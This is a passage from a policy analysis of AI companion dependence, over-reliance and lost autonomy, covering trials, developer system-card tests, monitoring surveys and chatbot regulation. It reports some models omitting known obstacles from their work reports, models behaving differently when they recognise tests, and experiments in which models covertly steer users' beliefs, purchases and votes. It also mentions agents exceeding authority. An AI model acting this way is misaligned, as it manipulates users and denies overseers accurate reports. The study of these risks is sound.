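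Reminders might also cause distress. A man who feels that only his chatbot supports him may feel more alone when reminded that it is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that some users might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They have not shown that reminders cause these harms, but they give good reasons to test reminders before requiring them and to avoid sending them during emotional conversations. China's rule could lead companies to send them during such conversations, because it requires a reminder when a company finds signs of over-dependence, which may well be when the user is most upset.

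A notice that discloses a chatbot's purpose might work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group saw an "AI-generated" label modelled on the EU's design, and another saw a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. The second notice reduced persuasion. The law could similarly require companion chatbot companies to disclose which features they designed to keep customers talking. But the result may not carry over, because resisting an argument in one conversation is different from resisting an attachment that builds over months.

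No trial appears to support China's threshold of two hours' continuous use for reminding users how long they have spent. Fang and colleagues could not have tested it, because their heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots. The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the rest several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. Only five of the 74 reported companionship-related uses, so the pattern may be different among lonely adults. Still, the survey suggests that a timer for continuous use could miss many of the people it is meant to help.

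### Less flattery and easier exits

Changing the product does not depend on users acting on a notice. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that making a chatbot less eager for a relationship would reduce attachment with little downside, since people found the cold versions just as helpful and came to like them more over the month. But making every chatbot as cold as possible would be a mistake. Among participants who chose to say goodbye at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

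That trial did not test flattery separately. Milton and colleagues asked about 15 design features, and answers from people who considered themselves dependent differed significantly from other users' answers only on validation, meaning the chatbot's support for the user's thoughts and feelings. The dependent group said validation somewhat increased their use. This is some reason to limit flattery, but it relies on people's own explanations of their behaviour. A professional manner is also not enough to protect heavy users. In Fang and colleagues' trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

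*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' over-reliance on AI companions, recommends that chatbots show no jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave, and that users be able to delete a chatbot's memories of them. The study does not measure the effect of these design recommendations. But a rule protecting easy exit needs less proof than a ban on attachment, because it only stops companies from pressuring users who have decided to leave and takes nothing away from those who want to stay.

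### Detecting dependence without reading messages

A duty to help dependent users is more intrusive, because the company first has to find them, and the signs are often in their most private messages. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told her chatbot that it had helped keep her alive, and later that she felt "really guilty" for not spending more time with it. Another was sad to be confiding in an AI because they felt there was no one else.

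People have reason to want such messages kept private. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* identified 552 posts in which Character.AI users felt ashamed, or expected to, if others found their conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also point out, in a report by the Milwaukee radio station WUWM, that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer.

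Detection would also be unreliable. In Milton and colleagues' study, users who described themselves as dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence questionnaires, so even direct questions may miss people who think they have a problem. A detector could also raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 users are dependent, and a detector finds 40 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 950. The service would send 135 warnings, 95 of them to people who are not dependent.

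A company could count users' visits without reading their messages, although frequent use does not prove harm. The privacy objection is much weaker against rules on design. A regulator could test whether a product induces dependence by trying different versions on volunteers, as Kirk and colleagues did, without searching anyone else's conversations.

### What the evidence supports for adults and minors

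The evidence supports banning companies from obstructing adults who try to leave or simulating distress when they do. It also supports requiring large companion services to test how their designs affect attachment over several months. It does not yet support a ban on all designs that make adults attached, since no trial described here has shown that warmth causes lasting harm, and some people find real relief. China's ban can be read as applying only when a company has also damaged the user's relationships, and it is easier to defend on that reading.

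There is less experimental evidence about minors. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to read two conversations. In one, the chatbot promised to always be there, and in the other it made clear that AI has no feelings. The children felt closer to the first chatbot, and those who preferred it had poorer relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety. They only read the conversations, so the study cannot show that such a chatbot would make them dependent. Stricter rules for minors are still a reasonable precaution, because the argument from free choice is much weaker for a 12-year-old than for an adult.

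To decide between a ban on inducing dependence and a duty to inform, researchers would need to compare the two. They could randomly give new adult subscribers the ordinary product, the same product with a clear notice about the features that encourage attachment, or a version without those features. They would follow everyone for at least a year, including people who switched to another app, and measure loneliness, time spent with other people and whether those who wanted to cut down managed to do so. The last measure would help distinguish users who are happy with their AI companion from those who feel unable to leave it.

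Each group would need about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one-in-23 difference that Kirk and colleagues found. If the notice worked as well as the redesign, a duty to inform would be enough. The case for a ban would be much stronger if the redesign reduced harm and the notice didn't, and lonely people still got the relief they came for.

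## Three meanings of lost autonomy and the evidence for each

People can depend emotionally on a chatbot and still make their own decisions, or let it decide everything without feeling any attachment to it. Frameworks that mention autonomy mostly address decisions, but they protect people from at least three different things.

Steering means that an AI system changes someone's choice without their knowledge. This would happen if the lonely adult asked his chatbot which phone to buy and it favoured a sponsor's phones without telling him. Delegation means that people knowingly hand over decisions until they no longer make them, for example if he told the chatbot to handle all his spending from now on. Lost ability means that a person, a profession or a society can no longer do without the system. He would have lost an ability if, five years later, he could not manage a week's shopping without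 the chatbot.

| Meaning | Where it appears | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The EU's bans in Article 5; Taiwan's example of serious harm under B2 | The person would have chosen differently had they known of the influence |
| Delegation | Taiwan's definition of B2 | The person used to make these decisions and now knowingly leaves them to AI |
| Lost ability | Taiwan's social-order example under B1; China's concern for independent learning | People do worse without AI than they did before, or than they would have done had they never used it |

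China's Framework 2.0 and the EU's code of practice also discuss AI systems escaping human control. This is a separate problem, because all three losses of autonomy can happen with a system that obeys every instruction. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs mostly separates the two problems. Its subtype A4 includes systems that acquire resources or develop new abilities on their own, and B6 covers AI agents that exceed their authority, including groups of agents that trigger one another before people can step in. But the definition of B2 also mentions AI decisions that affect human control, so an official could record an agent that escaped control there too.

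The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. Autonomy involves authenticity, which means having values and motives that are one's own, and agency, which means being able to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, such as understanding and planning. Steering damages authenticity, and lost ability damages competence. Delegation is harder to classify, because people who delegate willingly are acting on their own motives and may be free to stop.

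### Experiments on steering

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model covert goals, such as persuading people to put more money into the riskier of two funds. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

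On policy and finance, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. In the finance experiments, they also made people more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen investment. On health, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

In conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two were about equally effective at changing people's minds. This is a problem for the EU's main ban on manipulation, which requires both a manipulative or deceptive technique and a distorted decision. A regulator could find many appeals to guilt and fear in a chatbot's messages without showing that they affected anyone's decision. A company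 could also remove those tactics and influence people just as much with one-sided facts.

The experiments measure persuasion in general, and some participants may simply have heard a good argument. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to isolating steering. The researchers secretly labelled a fifth of the products in a shopping task as sponsored, and told one version of a chatbot to promote them while hiding that it was doing so. They later told participants about the sponsorship and let them choose again. A participant who then switches has good reason to say the first choice was not fully their own.

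Experiments on political persuasion have produced very different results. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's scientific panel on AI cites laboratory research in which a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, and reports that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment that randomised 3,160 users of an AI assistant. The assistant covertly argued an assigned side on universal basic income with some of them, and this had little effect on their political views.

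The difference may be partly due to exposure, since people in a laboratory have to discuss the chosen subject, while people using an assistant at home can talk about whatever they like. The laboratory figure is therefore good evidence of what a model can do in one focused conversation, but poor evidence of its likely effect on an electorate. The field result is reassuring about politics, but less so about people who ask a chatbot for financial advice every evening, because they give it many more chances to influence them.

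### Delegation in real conversations

The best evidence on delegation comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs and for those in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

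Some users asked the chatbot for the exact wording for romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next instruction. The chatbot also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked whether to shower or eat first.

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted on the chatbot's guidance against their own values, such as a user saying of a message they had sent, "it wasn't me". At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 of these daily. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

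Users also rated conversations with the potential for harm more favourably than average, but gave lower ratings to conversations in which they had already acted against their values. A user's satisfaction when handing over a decision is therefore weak evidence that they will be glad of it later.

The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person over months. It shows that people delegate personal decisions, but not that they gradually stop making their own, which is the change Taiwan's definition describes. It covers only one product, and two of its four authors work for the company that makes that product. A stronger study would follow volunteers for a year and record which decisions they still made themselves.

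### What people can do without the tool

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2025 colonoscopy study in which clinicians' detection rate without AI fell by about six percentage points within months of AI being introduced. This is worrying because these clinicians already knew how to do the job. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in workload or in the patients.

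Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose an AI tool raises a clinic's tumour detection rate by eight percentage points when it is running, but the rate falls six points below its old level when the tool is unavailable. The clinic would still detect more tumours overall unless the tool was unavailable more than 57% of the time. This calculation leaves out the skill clinicians need to catch the tool's mistakes. If they lose that too, the eight-point gain may shrink without anyone noticing.

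The evidence about thinking in general is weaker. The same report cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on critical thinking. People who already disliked hard thinking may have used AI more, and the result rests on self-ratings rather than a test. China's concern about independent learning is harder to test, because researchers have to compare students who have always used AI with others who learned without it.

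Many lost skills do not matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count deskilling as disempowering only when people need the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. A government should also care about skills people need when a system fails, such as triage, because patients keep arriving when the computers are down.

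### The man who happily delegates everything

Suppose a man lets an AI assistant choose his meals, job, friends and vote. Nobody has deceived him, he understands the arrangement, and he likes the results. He fits Taiwan's definition of lost autonomy, but it is not obvious that he has lost anything. People have long let spouses, religious superiors and financial advisers run large parts of their lives. Sharma and colleagues focus on whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether his judgements and actions reflect his own values, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself.

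That account works well while he still has values to compare with the assistant's choices. But people learn what they value partly by choosing and sometimes regretting it. Someone may discover that they care more about free time than money only after taking a well-paid job they hate. If the assistant has made every choice for ten years, he may have little basis for saying that it chose well. He might have been equally content with a different life, so his contentment is weak evidence that this one is his own.

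Choosing to delegate decisions to an AI assistant is itself an exercise of autonomy, so it seems wrong to say that a person loses autonomy by making that choice. He loses it if he can no longer tell whether the arrangement is working, or can no longer end it. The state has little reason to interfere if he would notice the assistant starting to favour employers who paid its maker, and could run his own life next month if the service closed. Otherwise, he has lost an ability and has become easy to influence.

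This test is reasonable, though it may seem too strict, because the man has handed over the judgement he would need to choose a new assistant. Few patients would notice if their doctor gave slightly worse advice, but a patient usually keeps enough judgement to find another doctor, and the doctor has professional duties to him.

A ban on full delegation would still be excessive, because it would stop even people who could resume making their own decisions at any time. A lighter rule could require assistants to keep a readable record of their decisions and the reasons for them. Sharma and colleagues suggest assistants might also check in with users from time to time. Forcing people to do tasks without AI is harder to justify, since it would take away some of the benefits they use it for.

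### Harm that no single case reveals

Some harms depend on how many people use AI in the same way. Suppose 20 hospitals each need eight nurses who can triage patients unaided when the software fails. If one hospital has only five, it can borrow three from its neighbours, so its loss of skill looks harmless. But if all 20 have only five, a failure that hit every hospital on the same night would leave them 60 nurses short.

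Steering can add up in a similar way. An assistant that changed the vote of one user in 200 would move 50,000 votes if it had ten million users. Few of those voters would suffer significant harm, which is the threshold in Article 5. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured effects below that threshold, partly because small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society. Article 5 also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try to count the votes together, but it would first have to detect a change that hardly any voter could notice.

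Sharma and colleagues discuss a broader version of this problem, known as gradual disempowerment. Replacing staff with AI may be sensible for one employer, but if most employers do it, people could lose much of their influence over the economy and culture, and with it their ability to keep both in line with human values. An assessment of one employer's software would not reveal this risk.

Case-by-case assessment can catch some of these harms if officials define the case broadly. Taiwan's health officials, for example, could consider triage tools in all 20 hospitals together. Grading risk partly by scale of use, as China's Framework 2.0 does, helps when one system has millions of users. Neither approach works as well when the harm comes from hundreds of small products in different sectors. The harm Taiwan gives as an example, a society becoming less able to cope by itself, could easily arise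 that way, with each ministry seeing only its part.

The main objection to acting on aggregate harm is that nobody has shown it is happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider effects of eroded autonomy "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring them. A government that blocked useful tools on this basis would certainly deprive people of their benefits to prevent a harm that might not occur. This uncertainty is a good reason not to ban the tools, and also a reason to start measuring their effects on autonomy.

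Lost ability would be the easiest to track. Some researchers recommend "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A health ministry could do this nationally by testing a random sample of nurses on simulated patients each year, without AI. If scores fell across the country, it could require regular practice without AI before a widespread failure exposed the problem. Steering would be harder to track because companies hold most of the records of people's conversations with AI. Delegation would be harder still, since there is no reliable count of the decisions people made for themselves before they had AI.

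## Which of these harms developers measure

AI companies hold most of the relevant records, so their choices about what to test largely determine what the public learns about over-reliance and emotional dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of a model's replies with each major release, but they publish studies of the effects on users much less often.

### What organisations struggle to monitor

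*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-4, surveys the problems organisations have in tracking AI systems once people are using them. The team began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. It then added papers that attendees recommended or other papers cited, for a total of 87. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team sorted the comments and papers into six kinds of monitoring.

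| Kind of monitoring | NIST's question | An example from the hospital or the chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether the triage tool stays accurate during a flu outbreak |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Whether the tool stays online overnight |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether nurses can see why the tool ranked a patient low |
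| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether an outsider could alter the rankings |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether the chatbot tells users that it is AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether a million companion users are better or worse off |

Over-reliance and emotional dependence fit best under human factors. But NIST's question for that category is mainly about the product, and a nurse can over-rely on even a transparent, high-quality tool. Deskilling is harder to place because it concerns the nurses themselves and how well they triage without the tool. The survey covers AI systems and the components they interact with directly, and leaves out broader social indicators.

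Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and covered a wider range of problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that human-factors monitoring is "relatively underexplored". They are right to be cautious, because neither the attendees nor the papers were a random sample. Still, people running these systems plausibly meet problems that researchers have not yet written about.

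The survey identifies six obstacles to this kind of monitoring. One is the shortage of research on feedback loops, in which people and AI systems change in response to each other. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the survey, also highlights this gap. Another obstacle is that usage records show little about what people wanted or how they saw the system. For example, Anthropic's analysis tool Clio cannot definitively determine what a user meant by a request.

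Organisations also know too little about how people behave with AI. One attendee asked how to document the ways a system changes its users' behaviour, which a hospital would need to know about its nurses. Another asked how to monitor sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. A fourth obstacle is not knowing who the users are. An attendee noted that the stakes change if they are children, doctors or people in elder care. Organisations also make too little use of telemetry, the usage data that software collects automatically.

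The last obstacle is that feedback is hard to collect, since people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. This makes emotional dependence especially hard to measure, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be happy with it.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. They work best when someone notices a distinct event, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. A nurse who accepts a wrong ranking may never learn that it was wrong, and a man who slowly loses touch with his friends has no single event to report. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on harms that affect thousands of people but may be impossible to observe in any one of them. One attendee complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

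### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "emotional reliance", OpenAI's term for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to its chatbot. In the card's contents list, no heading in the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment mentions over-reliance, sycophancy, manipulation or deskilling, though a test can address a harm without naming it.

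Some of OpenAI's honesty tests bear on over-reliance. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the card's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to summarise patients' records, and the model fails to open last night's blood results. Unless the summary mentions the failure, even a careful doctor may not know what to check and may rely on the summary too much. The test measures omissions that make over-reliance more likely, but it cannot measure how often doctors would have checked.

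Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes user wellbeing in its standard tests. The results on user wellbeing and mental health were broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5. These subjects overlap with emotional dependence, but a model could respond well to someone in crisis and still encourage a lonely adult to prefer it to his friends.

Anthropic also tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was more capable at this than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. The card for Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.2, also covers malicious influence campaigns, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such tests help people worried about propaganda estimate what a malicious customer could do with the model, but they do not measure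 whether the model manipulates the customer.

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro came closer to addressing that question because the model was trying to influence the people it talked to. The table lists these tests alongside the harms they come closest to measuring.

| Developer and test | What it measures | Result | Closest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: emotional reliance, users under 18 | Whether replies follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers | GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Emotional dependence |
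| OpenAI: reporting obstacles | Whether a model admits what blocked its work | GPT-6.2 models omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Over-reliance |
| Anthropic: mental health | How a model handles the subject | Opus 5.5 was comparable to Opus 5 | Emotional dependence, in part |
| Anthropic: influence campaigns | Skill at running a simulated covert campaign | Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, beat Opus 5 | Manipulation of the public |
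| Anthropic: 1.5 million real conversations | Possible distortion of beliefs; decisions handed to AI | Severe cases of each kind in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations | Loss of autonomy |
| Google DeepMind: nine experiments | Changes in participants' beliefs and choices | On policy and finance, the model changed beliefs more than written cards did | Manipulation |

None of these tests measures deskilling, and a test of a model probably couldn't. A developer could check whether its chatbot gives students hints instead of complete answers, but someone would have to test the students without the chatbot to find out whether they had learned anything.

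The companies also give these harms less weight in their rules for dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, when GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitoring. The tracked categories in the GPT-6.2 card are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A poor result on emotional reliance would not cross any of those thresholds, although OpenAI says it uses its safety tests to make sure a model's behaviour meets its "safety bar".

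Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its two newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, but the public version, Fable, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. These priorities are defensible, since a cyberattack or a biological weapon could do enormous harm very quickly. But they leave both companies without an agreed level of user dependence that would require them to delay a release.

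### How OpenAI scores emotional reliance

OpenAI introduced its emotional-reliance test in October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment.

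The test starts with a policy on what the model may not write. OpenAI gives the model conversations to respond to, and another language model judges whether each response breaks the policy. OpenAI called the resulting measure "not_unsafe". The GPT-6 Astra card uses a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which also covers actions the model takes.

Suppose the lonely adult tells his chatbot that he would rather talk to it than to his sister. A reply claiming that only the chatbot understands him would presumably fail, while one that sympathised and encouraged him to ring her would pass. If a model failed 30 of 1,000 such conversations, it would score 97%.

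Errors by the grading model can distort comparisons between models. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of the bad replies and wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. If an older model gives 30 bad replies in 1,000 and a newer model gives 15, the grader would record about 34 failures for the older model and 22 for the newer one. The published figures would show a fall of about a third, although failures had actually halved.

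The choice of conversations matters even more. OpenAI based its current tests on difficult examples from real use, including cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can exaggerate a new model's improvement. If two models each failed 5% of all conversations, with no overlap between their failures, they would be equally good overall. But on a test made up entirely of the older model's failures, the older model would score zero and the newer one 100%. OpenAI's test is not that extreme, but some of a new model's apparent improvement could come from this effect.

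OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also advises against comparing most scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change. Outsiders therefore cannot use the emotional-reliance scores from October 2025 and September 2026 to work out how much ChatGPT improved. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. This figure describes the model's replies and does not measure how many users were dependent before or after the update.

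OpenAI applies stricter rules for users under 18, with whom the model must not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of teenage safety, including emotional reliance, but it improved most on the eating disorder category and the category for age-restricted goods and activities.

The test's main weakness is that people can become attached through replies that each seem harmless. A grader looking for clearly unhealthy replies could pass every message from the moderately warm model that created the most attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The test also doesn't measure how often the man comes back or what he has stopped doing to make time.

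Longer simulated conversations would help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users behave adversarially. Such tests could reveal that a model holds firm at first but becomes possessive after 50 messages. They cannot measure whether people neglect their families, however, because the users are simulated.

Scores for a model may not apply to a product built on it. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the safeguards used in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may be safer than the model's score would indicate. Anthropic found that safety instructions on its own website improved the behaviour of Mythos 5.1. Other instructions could presumably make behaviour worse. If a company selling AI companions told the same model to play a devoted girlfriend, the developer's score would be a poor guide to how the product treated a lonely adult.

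Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Basing the conversations in an emotional-reliance test on real ones probably makes the test harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise it.

### Whether law explains the pattern

Some of these tests match what governments ask for. The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation, particularly of large populations, and Anthropic tests its models on influence campaigns. Most American rules on chatbot dependency protect minors, and OpenAI has separate tests for teenagers. NIST's guidance on over-reliance is voluntary. The EU's duty on automation bias does not apply yet, and it falls on companies such as the triage tool's maker. A developer whose model runs inside that tool has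 much less legal reason to study whether nurses rely on it too much.

But law cannot be the whole explanation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was in use by mid-August 2025, it announced that it was working on better tests for emotional distress. The Federal Trade Commission did not order companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots until September. OpenAI might have expected such an inquiry, but it did not start this work in response to one. OpenAI also tells its models not to encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, which goes further than most American state laws.

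Developers probably test for the harms they can see in a conversation. A grader can find a manipulative or clinging reply in the text. To identify over-reliance by a nurse, for example, the developer would also need to know whether the model's advice was right, whether she checked it, and what she would have done without it. Her hospital has some of that information, but the developer usually has none. Rao and colleagues cite a similar complaint, that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on information from its customers.

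EU developers can test a model for manipulation before anyone uses it, while China's security assessment for companion services uses data from real users. This data includes how many users a service has, how old they are and how long they spend on it. These figures could help a regulator spot a service that attracts many elderly people or takes up a lot of their time, although they do not measure harm.

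An average could still hide the users who most need help. Suppose people spend an average of one hour a day on each of two services. On the first, everyone spends an hour. On the second, a tenth of users spend six hours and the rest about 27 minutes. The second service's developer has far more reason to look for dependence. A regulator would learn more from the full distribution, and more still from asking heavy users whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

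### Why companies study replies more than users

Developers can quickly test a model's replies in thousands of conversations before release, and repeat the tests after changing the model, without exposing anyone to harm. A study of users needs volunteers, a comparison group and enough time for dependence to develop. One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

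Developers also release new models faster than long studies can finish. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, less than 11 weeks later. A four-week trial could just about fit between them, but a year-long one would outlast several models. This is a good reason not to delay every release for a year-long study, but a weaker reason not to do one at all, because features such as voice, memory and a persistent character can carry over to a new model.

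Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because conversation logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and removing detail to protect users also removes evidence of harm. Even a company that analyses its own logs sees only what people type, so it would not learn that a user had stopped seeing his friends unless he mentioned it.

Studies of real conversations can reveal trends that a fixed set of test conversations would miss. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) reports that conversations with potential for disempowerment, meaning those that might undermine a user's own judgement, appear to be increasing. The cause could be a change in the model, in who uses it or in what they ask, and a company would need to know which before deciding what to fix.

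Workshop attendees also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data is easy to find, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it. Both apply to emotional reliance. If companies compete on the score, they may train models to avoid phrases that graders recognise as clinging, while leaving in place the features that bring people back each night.

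Researchers could test whether the emotional-reliance score is a good substitute for studying users. They could randomly assign consenting adults to versions of a chatbot with different scores and follow them for a year. If people using the higher-scoring versions were less likely to neglect their friends or struggle to cut down their chatbot use, developers could rely on the score, which is cheaper than a user study, for most releases. If users fared the same whatever the score, a company that improved its score would have changed its chatbot's wording without reducing dependence.

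## What each framework gives firms a reason to do

A company can meet a legal duty without reducing the harm it is meant to address. One way to judge a law is to find the cheapest way to comply, then ask whether nurses would catch more errors, or lonely adults would be better off, if every firm chose it. This test is useful because a law matters most for firms that would otherwise do little, and they are the most likely to look for the cheapest option. Many other firms will do more than the minimum because they care about their users or their reputation.

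### Leaving the EU's high-risk list

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk duties even though its use is on the high-risk list. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
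- It does a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Complying with the high-risk duties instead would cost an estimated €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the triage tool's maker could not avoid the duties by requiring a nurse to confirm each ranking, because adding a person does not change what the tool is for. Dividing the tool into harmless-looking modules would not work either, since regulators would assess them together if their joint output influenced decisions about patients. The maker also could not rely on terms of service that exclude triage if the sales material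 promoted that use.

Calling the ranking "decision support" would not exempt it either. Under the draft, a tool may count as preparatory, and so be exempt, if it supplies general information, such as references to the relevant rules. A tool that makes a specific recommendation about a case plays a "decisive role" and is not exempt. This distinction fits the evidence on over-reliance, since people often follow wrong advice that they are free to reject.

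The remaining lawful option is to limit what the tool shows. The vendor could remove the ranking and show each patient's vital signs beside the hospital's triage rules. Nurses could no longer defer to a ranking, but they would also lose its help. In the earlier example, nurses who had been checking the tool's work might go from 97 correct rankings in 100 to about 90.

Trimming a system's functions can do more good in recruitment. Mayer Brown gives the example of software that writes job descriptions. The software could be exempt if a person has already chosen the required qualifications, but it is high-risk if it generates them itself. An employer who wants the exemption therefore has to decide what the job requires.

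Trimming the triage tool may not be enough to qualify it for the exemption. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's health, so a tool that assesses how ill each patient is would probably remain high-risk. The exemption is also unavailable if the tool is high-risk as a medical device. These limits protect patients, but they also remove an incentive to have nurses decide first, which is one of the better-supported remedies for over-reliance. Without the limits, a tool that flagged possible mistakes only after the nurse had entered her own ranking might have qualified as improving completed work.

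A vendor could still misclassify its tool and hope nobody notices. If this saved €40,400, even a 5% chance of a €1 million fine would outweigh the saving on average. Regulators can search the database for doubtful exemptions, but a vendor that claims its tool was never on the high-risk list does not have to register an exemption. The draft is also not binding, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

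The draft gives the companion chatbot's company a reason to avoid data on how people type, as well as voice recordings. It treats a person's way of typing as biometric, so the chatbot could be high-risk if it infers the man's mood from how he types rather than from his words.

### Defences based on NIST

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* names NIST AI 600-1 in one of its defences. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of that document or another recognised framework. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback, whether or not it follows NIST. The law therefore gives companies a reason to look for problems, but following NIST is not a defence in itself.

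Documenting human-AI configuration would probably not be enough for the defence, because a chatbot company could list its product's human-like features without discovering any violation. But the Act does not define substantial compliance, and NIST says its suggested actions are not a checklist, so a company could argue that a few well-chosen documents were sufficient. It could also choose another framework with less material on dependence. The defence refers to NIST's latest version, so it would change if NIST removed material on human-AI configuration.

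More importantly, the Texas law barely covers the harms discussed here. Its ban on manipulation applies only to AI intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A company could deliberately make a lonely adult dependent on its chatbot without breaking that ban, so it would need no defence.

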